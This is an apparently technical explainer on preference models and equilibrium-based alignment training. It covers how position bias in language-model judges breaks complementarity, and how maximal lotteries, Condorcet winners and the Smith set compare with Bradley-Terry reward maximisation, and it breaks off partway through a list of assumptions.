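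PairRanker gives each candidate a score that depends on the other candidate and on their order. Its confidence that the first candidate is better is the first score minus the second. Within a single reading, this is a Bradley-Terry model, but reversing the order requires a second reading, which produces new scores for both candidates. Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.7 when A comes first, while A scores 0.9 and B scores 0.8 when B comes first. Applying the logistic function to the differences gives M(A, B) = σ(0.5) = 0.62 and M(B, A) = σ(−0.1) = 0.48. The model favours A both times, but the outputs sum to 1.10 instead of 1.

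Jiang and colleagues trained PairRanker on 100,000 instructions, each with answers from 11 open models. The labels came from automatic metrics that compare an answer with a reference answer, not from human choices. An instruction with 11 answers has 55 possible pairs, but they found that training on five per instruction was enough. They shuffled the order of the candidates within each training pair because the two orders might produce inconsistent results.

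Shuffling the order of the responses promotes complementarity because preference models usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, which is lowest when the output for each input equals the observed frequency of the label. If the data always listed the preferred response first, the best possible model would output 1 for every input, and its outputs for the two orders would sum to 2. With shuffled data, the best output is P(y ≻ y') for one order and P(y' ≻ y) for the other. These sum to 1, so a perfectly trained model would be complementary.

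In practice, training stops short of that optimum. The loss treats the two orders as unrelated inputs and never compares their outputs, so it does not directly penalise a mismatch. Most pairs that the model later judges are not in the training data, and its errors on a new pair can differ between the two orders. Shuffling removes the incentive to favour one position but does not force the outputs to agree. In addition to shuffling, Jiang and colleagues' PairRanker processes every pair in both orders when it ranks answers, which takes 110 comparisons for 11 answers instead of 55. By default, it scores each answer by the model's total confidence in that answer when it is shown first, minus the model's total confidence in its rivals when they are shown first.

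Munos and colleagues assume complementarity in their theory, which lets them define the second player's payoff as one minus the first player's. They train their preference model with cross-entropy on pairs in which both responses come from the same policy. Each pair is therefore equally likely to appear in either order, so a perfectly trained model would satisfy complementarity, but a model trained on finite data might not. Their training algorithm draws one response from the current policy and one from an opponent, and uses the model's probability that the first beats the second as the reward. As they describe it, the algorithm never uses the probability for the reverse order, so it would not detect a case where the two probabilities don't sum to one.

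*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters from the LLM-Blender project, to supply the payoffs for equilibrium training. It trains versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B against their own earlier responses. The paper describes the game as constant-sum, which is true of PairRM's outputs only to the extent that PairRM is complementary.

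### Judges that write a verdict

A third type of preference model is a prompted judge, a language model instructed to name the better of two responses. Developers can get a probability from it by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the possible verdicts, such as the letters A and B, or by counting its written verdict as 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 1/2 for a tie.

With written verdicts, the probability gap |M(y, y') + M(y', y) − 1| can take only three values. It is 0 when the judge picks the same response in both orders or declares a tie both times, 1/2 when it declares a tie in only one order, and 1 when it picks the same position twice, and therefore a different response each time. A judge that slightly favors one position can therefore have a gap of 1 on a close pair, where its underlying probabilities might violate complementarity by only a few hundredths.

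Generative reward models are language models trained specifically to judge responses, usually by writing out some reasoning before the verdict. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* compares several, including RRM, RM-R1 and its own Rubric-ARM. Rubric-ARM first writes a list of criteria for the prompt, then judges both responses against it. Its developers shuffled the order of the responses during training, as PairRanker's did.

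The same study then used Rubric-ARM to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model, in two ways. The first was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. The researchers kept only the pairs for which Rubric-ARM picked the same winner in both orders. This removes contradictory labels but also many of the closest pairs, so the policy learns mainly from clear differences. The second was reinforcement learning, in which the judge compared each new response with a reference response in both orders. The reward was the average of the two results, so a response that won in only one order earned 1/2. The model's average score across three benchmarks rose from 46.8 to 55.4, compared with 52.3 when RM-R1 was the judge. The two judges also differ in other ways, so these results do not show how much of the gain came from handling the order effects.

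### Flipped verdicts and probability gaps

Most measurements of position bias count flipped verdicts, pairs on which the judge picks a different winner when the order changes, but the preference game depends on the probability gap. The order-effect model of Cai, Fan and colleagues relates the two. The table uses b = 0.5, a moderate advantage for the response shown first.

| r(A) − r(B) | M(A, B) | M(B, A) | Gap | Verdict flips |
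|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.24 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.24 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.20 | No |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.05 | No |

The verdict flips only when the score difference is smaller than b, but the gap shrinks gradually as the difference grows. At a difference of 1, no verdict flips, yet the gap is still four-fifths of its maximum. A flip can also make a small violation look large. A judge with M(A, B) = M(B, A) = 0.51 flips on the pair, although the two probabilities sum to only 0.02 more than 1.

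Random variation in the verdicts complicates the count further. Suppose a judge picks A over B with probability p whichever response comes first. The judge is complementary, but if a researcher samples one verdict in each order, the two will name different winners with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 18% for p = 0.9, 32% for p = 0.8, and 50% for p = 0.5. If the judge can also declare ties, the chance of a mismatch rises to at most two-thirds, when A, B and a tie are equally likely. A flip rate below these limits could be pure noise, but a rate above two-thirds shows that the order itself affects the verdicts. Researchers can remove most of the noise by setting the judge's temperature to zero, which makes it choose the most probable verdict each time.

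Researchers also need to show each pair in both orders, because with only one order they can mistake a cycle for position bias. Suppose a judge reproduces the three voters' preferences, so that A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 2/3, and has no order effect. If A is shown first against B, B against C, and C against A, the order-effect model fits all three results perfectly with equal scores for A, B and C and b = 0.69, the log-odds for a probability of 2/3. The judge then appears to have no cycle and a strong preference for whatever comes first. Cai, Fan and colleagues prove that showing each pair in only one order can be enough to estimate b, but their proof assumes that the judge has no cycles. Showing every pair in both orders, as they did in their own experiments, separates the two explanations.

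### How often verdicts depend on order

Feng and colleagues built SAGE, a benchmark of 650 questions with six answers each that measures a judge's consistency without human labels. The answers come from six models of very different ability in the easy version, and all from Gemini-2.5-Flash in the hard version. Each judge compares all 15 pairs of answers to a question in both orders, and may declare a tie. A pair counts as inconsistent if the second verdict is not the exact reverse of the first.

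In a preliminary check on 1,120 pairs, the inconsistency rate was 76.2% for Llama3-8B-Instruct, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 25.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. Noise alone can produce a rate of at most two-thirds, so order must have affected Llama's verdicts, but noise could in principle explain the other two rates. The full benchmark covers 13 judges.

| Judge | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
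| Qwen3-235B | 9.8% | 33.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 38.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.5% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 27.9% | 46.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |

The study's abstract reports that Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5 both fail on nearly a quarter of difficult cases. The study's results match this for Gemini-2.5-Pro, but show a much higher failure rate for GPT-5-Chat. On the hard pairs, GPT-5-Chat's failure rate was below 30% for mathematics and safety questions, but 57.1% for questions that test precise instruction-following.

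The hard column is the relevant one for equilibrium training because a policy that trains against its own responses produces pairs of similar quality, as Gemini-2.5-Flash did here. Rates on the hard pairs were roughly three times those on the easy pairs, as the order-effect model predicts. The style of Gemini's answers does not seem to explain the difficulty. When Feng and colleagues replaced them with Qwen3-235B's, the score of the judge they retested moved only from 38.8% to 38.6%.

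The researchers acknowledge that these figures combine position bias with noise. Changing the temperature made little difference to the scores, which suggests that noise is not the main cause. They attribute part of the inconsistency to judges that apply different criteria to different pairs of answers to the same question. When a judge wrote one set of criteria per question and applied it to every pair, the rate of inconsistency fell by 16.1%, which leaves most of it unexplained.

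Fine-tuning models as judges helped more. On the hard pairs, five of six fine-tuned judges had inconsistency rates 21% to 35% lower than their base models, while the sixth, JudgeLRM-3B, had a rate 10% higher. The base model Qwen2.5-7B had a rate of 81.5%, which noise cannot explain, and the best judge fine-tuned from it still had a rate of 52.8%. Letting several copies of a model debate before the verdict usually increased inconsistency.

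In a smaller test with 50 questions, 20 graduate-level annotators were inconsistent on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard pairs. Feng and colleagues take this as a warning against treating human labels as a gold standard. A different person judged each order, so the test cannot separate disagreement between people from any order effect. The result is therefore not evidence that human preferences violate complementarity. If order had no effect and nobody declared a tie, a population split 79 to 21 on every pair would also be inconsistent on about 33% of pairs.

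### Ties and the direction of the bias

SAGE counts a tie in one order and a winner in the other as inconsistent, and its headline figures do not separate these cases from full reversals. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026), which presents a statistical method for combining conflicting human and machine verdicts, reports them separately for three judges. The judges compared summaries from the SummEval dataset in both orders at temperature zero, so sampling noise should have had little influence. They could answer only A, B or C (a tie). The table shows the pairs on which the answer depended on the order.

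| Judge | Chose the first summary both times | Chose the second summary both times | Tie in one order only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | 36 | 142 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | 29 | 329 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | 113 | 908 |

Ties account for 9% to 25% of the order-dependent results, so most are full reversals, at least on this task. The paper's main SummEval analysis covers 1,000 pairs. If the table covers the same pairs, order affected the verdict on 14%, 33% and 91% of them. Using the written verdicts as payoffs would then give average probability gaps of about 0.12, 0.31 and 0.85.

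All three judges favoured the second summary, Claude Haiku 4.5 almost always. Zhang and colleagues fit a model with a term for position, much like the b of Cai, Fan and colleagues. For two equally good summaries, the fitted values imply that the second one wins 55% of the time with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 76% with GPT-4o-mini and 99% with Claude Haiku 4.5, ignoring ties. The corresponding gaps are 0.11, 0.52 and 0.98. Because the model is fitted to verdicts, these figures estimate how often a judge picks the second summary across many similar pairs, not the judge's own probability for any one pair.

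The prompt may have made the problem worse by telling the judges to output a single letter, which left no room for reasoning. Xu and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning reduced position bias, and Feng and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b, an open model with adjustable reasoning effort, became somewhat more consistent at higher effort. Claude Haiku 4.5 might do much better with a different prompt, but with this one its verdicts would depend mainly on order.

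Cai, Fan and colleagues gathered a broader set of verdicts by asking 21 judges, 18 open models and three commercial ones, to compare pairs of responses. The pairs came from Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, which contain chatbot conversations, and PandaLM, which contains responses to instructions. All three collections have human labels. The judges saw each pair in both orders and gave about 410,000 verdicts. Between 6.6% and 11.1% of verdicts were ties, depending on the collection, but the rate for individual judges ranged from 0.2% to 24.7%. The researchers dropped a further judge because more than half of its verdicts were ties. The main analysis leaves out all ties, and counting them as half a win for each side led to the same broad conclusions. Position could still affect ties, since a judge might declare a tie more often in one order than in the other.

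The study identifies five judges as sensitive to order: Claude Haiku 4.5 and four open models, among them a small version of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-30B with reasoning switched off. For these, the researchers simulated a careless experiment in which only 5% of the pairs appeared in the reverse order. A ranking that ignored order predicted human choices markedly worse, while a ranking with an order effect for each judge stayed stable, so the order effects were large enough to distort conclusions about which language models people prefer. Each estimate of b is an average over many prompts, because the study scores whole language models instead of individual responses. A judge that favours the first response on some prompts and the second on others could have an average near zero and still violate complementarity on most pairs.

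### Accuracy in each order

The Rubric-ARM study measured position bias through accuracy instead of flips. It tested five judges on six benchmarks with known correct choices, once in the original order, once with every pair reversed, and once with random reversals. RRM-7B's 46-point change, described earlier, was the largest for any judge and benchmark. The change for each judge, averaged over the benchmarks, was:

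- RRM-7B: 22.1 points
- RM-R1-7B, built on DeepSeek: 6.2 points
- RM-R1-7B, built on Qwen: 4.6 points
- Rubric-RM, a predecessor of Rubric-ARM: 2.5 points
- Rubric-ARM: 1.3 points

The share of verdicts that flipped is at least as large as the change in accuracy, but it can be much larger. On PPE-IFEval, the benchmark with the 46-point change, Rubric-ARM was right 71.8% of the time in one order and 71.0% in the other. The share of its verdicts that flipped could be anywhere from under 1%, if it made nearly all the same mistakes both times, to 57%, if it made entirely different ones.

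Accuracy is also insensitive to a preference for one position if the correct response comes first in half the pairs, since the bias then helps as often as it hurts. But the correct response must usually be in the same position in PPE-IFEval and IFBench, because RRM-7B's accuracy changed by more than 40 points on them. A strong position bias in Rubric-ARM would also have changed its accuracy substantially on these benchmarks, but the change was less than two points. Rubric-ARM therefore has little overall preference for either position, though it may still be inconsistent on individual pairs.

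The study attributes much of this stability to shuffling during training, but the comparison cannot confirm that because the judges also differ in many other ways. Rubric-RM, which also uses written criteria but was not trained with the same reinforcement learning, was more stable than the judges without criteria. This fits Feng and colleagues' finding that fixed criteria make a judge more consistent.

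### Newer models and the models in equilibrium training

A developer cannot infer a judge's order consistency from its age or general ability. Gemini-2.5-Pro was the most consistent judge on SAGE, but GPT-5-Chat, a model from the same year, did worse on the hard pairs than Qwen3-4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop. Of the three judges in the BayesJudge study, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the most consistent and Claude Haiku 4.5 the least, although both are newer than the third, GPT-4o-mini. Cai, Fan and colleagues also found Claude Haiku 4.5 to be order-sensitive, on different tasks. None of the four studies tests the strongest models of late 2026, so the rates above are a poor guide to how those would perform.

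The four studies also do not measure how far the models that matter most for the preference game depart from complementarity. They test prompted judges and generative reward models, not PairRM or the preference model of Munos and colleagues, and they record verdicts or accuracy, not output probabilities. Shi and colleagues point out that the models used in equilibrium training do not guarantee complementarity, which follows from their design, but the gap could be 0.01 or 0.5. The results for prompted judges do not show how large PairRM's gap is. It could be smaller than a chat model's, because PairRM lets every token draw on every other and PairRanker's training shuffled the candidates. It could also be larger, because PairRM is a much smaller model and has less capacity to learn that order is irrelevant.

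Anyone with access to a preference model can measure the gap by running each pair in both orders, adding the two probabilities, and checking how far the sum is from 1. The pairs should come from the policy under training, since SAGE shows that judges that look consistent on responses of varied quality can be several times less consistent on responses from a single model. The spread of the sums matters as well as their average. If every pair sums to 1.2, every pair gets the same bonus. If half the pairs sum to 1.4 and the rest to 1.0, the average is still 1.2, but the bonus depends on which responses the model compares.

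## What policy is the equilibrium when complementarity holds?

If a preference model makes no errors, the payoffs of the preference game are the human shares P. Complementarity then holds automatically, and the equilibrium policy can be described precisely. This policy is the benchmark for games with distorted payoffs and for training that also penalises drift from the reference policy.

### A game worth one half

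The value of a game is the payoff that the first player gets when both players use equilibrium policies. In the exact preference game, it is always 1/2. Suppose both players use the same policy π. For two different responses y and y', the sum for P(π ≻ π) contains the terms π(y)π(y')P(y ≻ y') and π(y)π(y')P(y' ≻ y). By complementarity, these add up to π(y)π(y'), which is half of their combined weight. The same holds for every pair, so P(π ≻ π) = 1/2.

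An opponent can always copy the first player's policy, which gives an expected payoff of 1/2, so no policy can guarantee more than 1/2. The first player can also copy the opponent's policy, so no opponent can hold every policy below 1/2. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem states that the highest payoff the first player can guarantee equals the lowest payoff the opponent can hold them to, so both must be 1/2.

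The equilibrium policy π* therefore scores at least 1/2 against every response. The average of these scores, weighted by each response's probability under π*, is P(π* ≻ π*), which is exactly 1/2. Since no score is below 1/2, π* must tie with every response it gives with positive probability. This balance condition is enough to calculate the equilibrium in small cases.

### When one response beats all the others

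If there is a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium policy always gives it. This policy scores 1/2 against the winner and more against any other response, so its worst-case payoff is 1/2. Any other policy sometimes gives a response that loses to the winner, so it scores less than 1/2 against an opponent who always gives the winner. This holds however small the winner's majority is. If the winner beats a second response by only 52 to 48, a policy that gives the winner 90% of the time and the second response 10% of the time scores 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.48 = 0.498 against the winner, so it is not an equilibrium.

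Liu and colleagues prove the converse for preferences without ties. If no Condorcet winner exists, every response loses to some other response, so a policy that always gives the same one has a worst-case payoff below 1/2. The equilibrium must therefore be mixed. It must include at least three responses, because with only two, the one that loses to the other would score less than 1/2 against the mixture and violate the balance condition.

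The chance of a Condorcet winner depends on who supplies the preferences. For a fixed panel of labellers whose rankings follow the Luce model with bounded weights, Liu and colleagues prove that this chance falls towards zero as the number of responses n grows. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it falls like 1/√n for three labellers, n^(−2/3) for five, and 1/n for any even number. Their simulations follow these rates, but the proof's upper bound is below 100% only when n exceeds about 10^30, even with three labellers and equally good responses.

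They welcome the result because a mixed equilibrium keeps a language model from collapsing to a single answer. But much of this mixing, like the cycles the same model produces, would come from the panel's small size. In a very large population with unequal weights, the response with the largest weight is always a Condorcet winner.

### Why the equilibrium stays in the Smith set

Liu and colleagues also prove that, without ties, the equilibrium policy gives only members of the Smith set. If a policy gives responses outside the set 10% of the time, an opponent can win more than half of comparisons by using the same policy with those responses removed and the rest scaled up. In 90% of comparisons, both players then draw from the same distribution, so each wins half of them. In the other 10%, a response from outside the set meets a member of the set and wins less than half the time. No opponent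 can win more than half of comparisons against an equilibrium policy, so this policy is not one. A policy that gives only responses outside the set also fails, because it loses to any member of the set.

The first part of this argument needs complementarity. Without it, two players who draw from the same distribution might not each win half the time, and a gain within the 90% could offset the loss from the outsiders.

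The equilibrium policy does not have to use the whole Smith set. In an example from Liu and colleagues, four responses form a cycle in which y1 beats y2, y2 beats y3, y3 beats y4, and y4 beats y1. Also, y2 beats y4 and y3 beats y1, and every majority is two to one. The Smith set contains all four responses, but the equilibrium gives y1, y2 and y3 a third of the time each and never gives y4. Although y4 beats y1, it wins only 4/9 of comparisons with the mixture. When the Smith set has three members, the equilibrium always uses all of them.

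### Three responses in a cycle

Let y1 beat y2, y2 beat y3, and y3 beat y1. Write m12 for the margin P(y1 ≻ y2) − P(y2 ≻ y1), and define m23 and m31 in the same way, so that all three are positive. If the equilibrium policy gives the responses with probabilities p1, p2 and p3, the balance condition requires each response to have an average margin of zero against the policy:

- for y1: p2 × m12 = p3 × m31
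- for y2: p3 × m23 = p1 × m12
- for y3: p1 × m31 = p2 × m23

The solution is

p1 : p2 : p3 = m23 : m31 : m12

Each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

Suppose y1 beats y2 with probability 0.6, y2 beats y3 with 0.7, and y3 beats y1 with 0.9. The margins are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. The equilibrium policy gives each response a probability proportional to the margin between the other two, so the ratio is 0.4 : 0.8 : 0.2 and the policy is (2/7, 4/7, 1/7).

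| Policy | Against y1 | Against y2 | Against y3 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always y1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Always y2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Always y3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Equilibrium (2/7, 4/7, 1/7) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The equilibrium policy gives y2 the largest probability because y3 beats y1 by a large margin. Any policy that includes y1 is vulnerable to an opponent who gives y3, and y2 is the only response that beats y3.

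These three probabilities sum to 2.2, which breaks the triangle inequality, so no population of people with consistent rankings could produce them. At least a fifth of the people would have to hold the circular preference themselves. But the equilibrium depends only on the ratios of the margins. Halving every margin gives probabilities of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, which such a population can produce, and leaves the equilibrium at (2/7, 4/7, 1/7).

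A Bradley-Terry reward model leads to a very different policy. If each pair appears equally often in the data, the model ranks responses by their average win rates, which are 35% for y1, 55% for y2 and 60% for y3. The best-fitting scores are about 0, 0.55 and 0.69. The model reverses two of the three majorities, predicting that y2 beats y1 with probability 0.63 and y3 beats y2 with probability 0.53. A policy that maximises the score gives only y3, the equilibrium policy's least frequent response, although 70% of people prefer y2 to y3.

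The equilibrium policy is better than "always y3" only in the worst case. It beats that policy exactly half the time, as the balance condition requires, so people who compared the two side by side would see no difference in quality.

### A population of three types

Munos and colleagues give an example in which the preferences come from three types of people, each with an opinion about only one pair and no preference on the other two. Type 1 prefers y2 to y1, type 2 prefers y1 to y3, and type 3 prefers y3 to y2. Type 1 makes up 1/3 − ε of the population, and the other types 1/3 + ε/2 each. People without a preference split evenly, so the margin on each pair equals the share of people who have an opinion about it. The majorities form a cycle, and the three-response formula gives the equilibrium policy

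(1/3 + ε/2, 1/3 + ε/2, 1/3 − ε)

With ε = 0.01, the equilibrium policy chooses y1 and y2 33.8% of the time each and y3 32.3% of the time. The average win rates are 50.4% for y1, 49.6% for y2 and 50.0% for y3, so a policy that maximises a Bradley-Terry reward chooses only y1. Changing ε to −0.01 moves the equilibrium probabilities by at most two percentage points, but switches the reward-maximising policy entirely to y2. Munos and colleagues conclude that the equilibrium is less sensitive to the make-up of the population and better reflects its diversity.

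The claim about sensitivity holds only while the cycle lasts. If the first probability in the cycle with 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70 falls to 0.51, the equilibrium policy gives y2 65% of the time, y1 32% and y3 3%. If that probability falls to 0.49, y2 beats both of the others, and the equilibrium jumps to y2 every time. Equilibrium policies therefore also switch suddenly when a majority preference reverses.

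The claim about diversity also needs care, because the equilibrium policy gives y2 more often when type 1, the group that favours y2, shrinks.

### Maximal lotteries

Maximal lotteries, which come from work by Kreweras in 1965 and Fishburn in the 1980s, are voting theory's counterpart to equilibrium policies. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over candidates whose expected margin against every other distribution is at least zero, so it wins at least half the time against any of them. Halpern and colleagues note that, for one prompt with finitely many responses and no penalty for drift, maximal lotteries and equilibrium policies are the same. There is usually only one maximal lottery, though ties can produce several.

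*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) extends the connection to people who have no preference between two responses. If undecided people count as half a vote for each side, the policy with the best worst-case payoff is a maximal lottery. Labels from forced choices lead to the same policy if undecided people choose at random. If they tend to pick whichever response comes first, the two responses in each pair must be shown in random order.

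Known properties of maximal lotteries carry over to equilibrium policies. One is independence of clones, which means that adding an exact copy of a response does not change the total probability of that response. In the (2/7, 4/7, 1/7) example, adding a copy of y2 leaves y1 at 2/7 and y3 at 1/7, and the two copies of y2 share 4/7. A reward model's ranking does change. If all pairs of the four responses are compared equally often, the average win rates are 43% for y1, 53% for each copy of y2 and 50% for y3, so the top score moves from y3 to y2 although nobody's opinion has changed.

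Near-copies are harder, and language models produce many of them. Halpern and colleagues point out that a near-copy can change a maximal lottery however close it is to the original. Suppose 51% of people prefer y1 to y2, so that the equilibrium policy always gives y1. Now add a paraphrase of y1 that beats y1 by 51 to 49 but loses to y2 by 51 to 49. The three responses form a cycle with equal margins, and the equilibrium probability of y2 rises from 0 to 1/3. As a partial remedy for reward models, Halpern and colleagues describe a version of Bradley-Terry training that keeps scores stable when near-copies appear by giving less weight to responses in crowded regions. The method requires choosing a measure of how similar two responses are.

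### Majorities and compromises

The two approaches can disagree even without cycles. Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe a population in which two people rank three colours red, green, blue, and three people rank them blue, red, green. Blue beats each of the other colours by three to two, so it is the Condorcet winner. Red has a higher average win rate than blue, 70% against 60%, because everyone prefers red to green. A reward model therefore scores red highest. Liu and colleagues use a population with the same structure to prove that reward maximisation is not Condorcet consistent.

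Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this prediction with Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The prompt asked for a favourite colour out of red, blue and green, and they drew 2,048 comparisons from each artificial population. They trained one copy of the model with a reward model and another with a self-play method designed to approximate the maximal lottery.

| Population | Reward training | Self-play training |
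|---|---|---|
| Two prefer red to blue, three prefer blue to red | Blue | Blue |
| The same people, with green as a third option | Red | Blue |
| Three people whose rankings form a cycle | One arbitrary colour (green) | Each colour about a third of the time |

Except in the last cell, each entry is the answer the model gave almost every time. The experiment confirms that the theory describes what training does when there are only three one-word answers and the preferences are known exactly. It does not test whether the same holds for long responses, where training can compare only a tiny fraction of the possible responses.

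Maura-Rivero and colleagues regard the switch to red as a defect, since adding green should not affect the choice between red and blue. A defender of reward models could reply that red is a reasonable compromise, because nobody ranks it last, while two of the five people rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues describe average win rates as favouring broadly acceptable responses over ones that a narrow majority backs. The reply is weak because red's lead depends entirely on green. A language model can generate any number of poor alternatives, so their presence in the data is little evidence of what people want.

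Halpern and colleagues also compare policies by their average score over all annotators, instead of by majorities. Suppose each annotator privately scores every response between 0 and 1, and chooses between two responses by the Bradley-Terry formula, with score differences multiplied by a number η, so that a higher η means more consistent choices. In the worst case for large η, the best possible policy is about η/2 times as good as the equilibrium policy, and at least about η times as good as the reward-maximising one. No method that uses one comparison per annotator can guarantee a better factor than η/2. For η = 20, the factors would be roughly 10 and 20. These worst cases do not show which method does better on typical preferences.

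### When reward training picks the same response

If human preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, the response with the highest score is also the Condorcet winner, so reward maximisation and the preference game have the same solution. This assumes the policy can put all its probability on one response. If it can't, the two objectives may rank policies differently. Suppose one policy always gives a response with score 3, while another gives a response with score 0 in 60% of cases and score 10 in the rest. The second has the higher average score, 4 against 3, but people prefer the first policy's response 57% of the time.

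Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why reward models work well in practice if they fail the tests of social choice theory. They answer that developers usually pay for only one label per pair, so every recorded preference is 0 or 1. A response's average win rate is then the fraction of its comparisons that it won. A response that won all of them must come first, so the reward model always scores the Condorcet winner of the labels highest. If the labels contain no cycle, the model reproduces their whole ranking.

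However, the option that wins in the labels need not be the one that wins in the population. Suppose that, in the example with five people and three colours, one randomly chosen person labels each pair. Red always beats green and beats blue 40% of the time, so it wins both its comparisons with probability 0.40. Blue wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. In the remaining 24% of cases, the labels form a cycle. Red, which the reward model originally ranked first, is therefore still the most likely winner. A reward model that learns from many similar prompts in effect pools their labels, which restores the original average win rates.

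Xiao and colleagues propose a remedy that recovers the population's winner. Developers collect several labels per pair, replace them with the majority preference, and fit the Bradley-Terry model to those majority preferences. The scores then rank responses by how many others they beat, which is called the Copeland rule. For the five people, blue has two majority wins, red has one and green has none. When there are no ties, the Copeland rule also keeps the top response inside the Smith set. If the set contains k of the n responses, each member beats at least the n − k responses outside it, while a response outside it can beat at most n − k − 1 others.

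Majority labels thus give a reward model much of what the equilibrium offers without solving a game, but they cannot reproduce the equilibrium's mixture. In the (2/7, 4/7, 1/7) example, each response has exactly one majority win, so all three scores are equal. Training then does not push the policy away from the reference policy's proportions, whatever those are.

### Limits of the score itself

The results on average win rates and the Copeland rule assume that training can give each response any score. Real reward models compute scores from features, and in many the score is a weighted sum of numbers that a language model produces for the response. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that in some cases no weighted sum can reproduce the ranking by average win rates.

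Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, illustrate the difficulty with three responses that have a single feature, equal to 0, 1 and 2. A weighted sum can rank them in increasing or decreasing order of the feature, but it can never put the middle one first, even if everyone prefers it. Even when a weighted sum can produce a suitable ranking, fitting may not find it. For Bradley-Terry training and other common loss functions, there are populations in which everyone prefers one response to another but the best-fitting weighted sum scores the other higher. Nasipuri and colleagues also report that majority labels do not solve the problem, because no method that uses only majority verdicts is guaranteed to respect unanimous preferences when scores must be weighted sums.

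Their own method adds a correction to each response's weighted sum, choosing the smallest corrections that respect every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as possible. If the majority preferences form cycles, the method first drops enough of them to break the cycles. The corrections exist only for responses in the data, so the deployed model must use the weighted sum alone. The researchers therefore also penalise the sum for each pair it gets wrong. On Machine Deliberation, a dataset with labels from individual annotators, the resulting model violated 16% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than a model trained with ordinary Bradley-Terry.

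In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) argue that richer features have a drawback, although they seem to be the natural solution. The paper splits the avoidable part of a reward model's training loss into an embedding loss, which comes from features that fail to distinguish responses, and an agreement cost, which comes from preferences that no single score can reproduce.

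Suppose three responses form a cycle in which each is preferred to the next by a two-to-one majority. If the features cannot tell two of the responses apart, the model must predict an even split between them. If the features distinguish all three, a pairwise model can represent the cycle, but the best reward model still predicts an even split for every pair. Its loss is 0.693 per comparison, compared with 0.637 for a perfect pairwise model.

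In experiments with synthetic preferences, joke ratings and sushi rankings, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the researchers added features. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. Cycles alone cannot explain this, because a model can always ignore added features, so adding them never raises the lowest achievable loss. The intermediate optimum must come from how the scores were fitted, for example from limited data or incomplete training. Still, as features improve, cycles account for more of the remaining error. A pairwise preference model can remove the error due to cycles, but a reward model cannot.

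## Why does Smith consistency depend on complementarity?

When the payoffs are the human shares P, the equilibrium policy gives only members of the Smith set. Training has no access to P, so it uses the outputs of a learned model, which can misstate the size of a majority or give two outputs for a pair that do not sum to one. Shi and colleagues prove that the policy stays within the Smith set despite misstated sizes if the model gets the direction of every majority right and its outputs are complementary. Without complementarity, a model that favours the right response in every pair can still lead to a policy that gives only one response, which loses to all the others.

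### Payoffs as a function of preferences

Shi and colleagues study a wider family of games, in which the payoff is a function of the preference probability instead of the probability itself:

maximise over π the minimum over π' of Σ π(y) π'(y') Ψ(P(y ≻ y'))

The payoff map Ψ can be any function from [0, 1] to the real numbers. Setting Ψ(t) = t gives the ordinary preference game. Adding a constant to every payoff or multiplying every payoff by a positive constant does not change which policy has the best worst case, so the margin, Ψ(t) = 2t − 1, leads to the same policy as Ψ(t) = t.

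Voting theorists studied such games decades earlier. *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes*, by Brandl, Brandt and Stricker, describes a family of voting rules that Fishburn introduced in 1984. Each rule applies a function τ to the majority margins and solves the resulting game. The function must be nondecreasing and odd, meaning that τ(−m) = −τ(m) for every margin m. The steeper the function, the more weight the rule gives to large majorities. Oddness is a natural requirement in an election, because a margin of three votes for one candidate is a margin of minus three for the other. Shi and colleagues drop both requirements and ask which properties still hold.

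We can view a learned model M as a distorted copy of the human shares, with M(y, y') = Ψ(P(y ≻ y')). An overconfident model, for example, might turn 0.6 into 0.8 and 0.4 into 0.2. This is a simplification, because a fixed Ψ gives the same output for all pairs with the same human share, whereas a real model's errors depend on the texts. Shi and colleagues allow Ψ to be random, which accounts for some of this variation. They also assume that the developer sets M(y, y) to 1/2, so that a response always ties with itself.

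The theorems rest on three assumptions:

- No two different responses tie, so the value Ψ(1/2) arises only when a response meets itself.
- For the results on mixed policies and Smith consistency, Ψ is continuous at 1/2. The payoff for a pair that divides people almost evenly is then close to the payoff for a response against itself.
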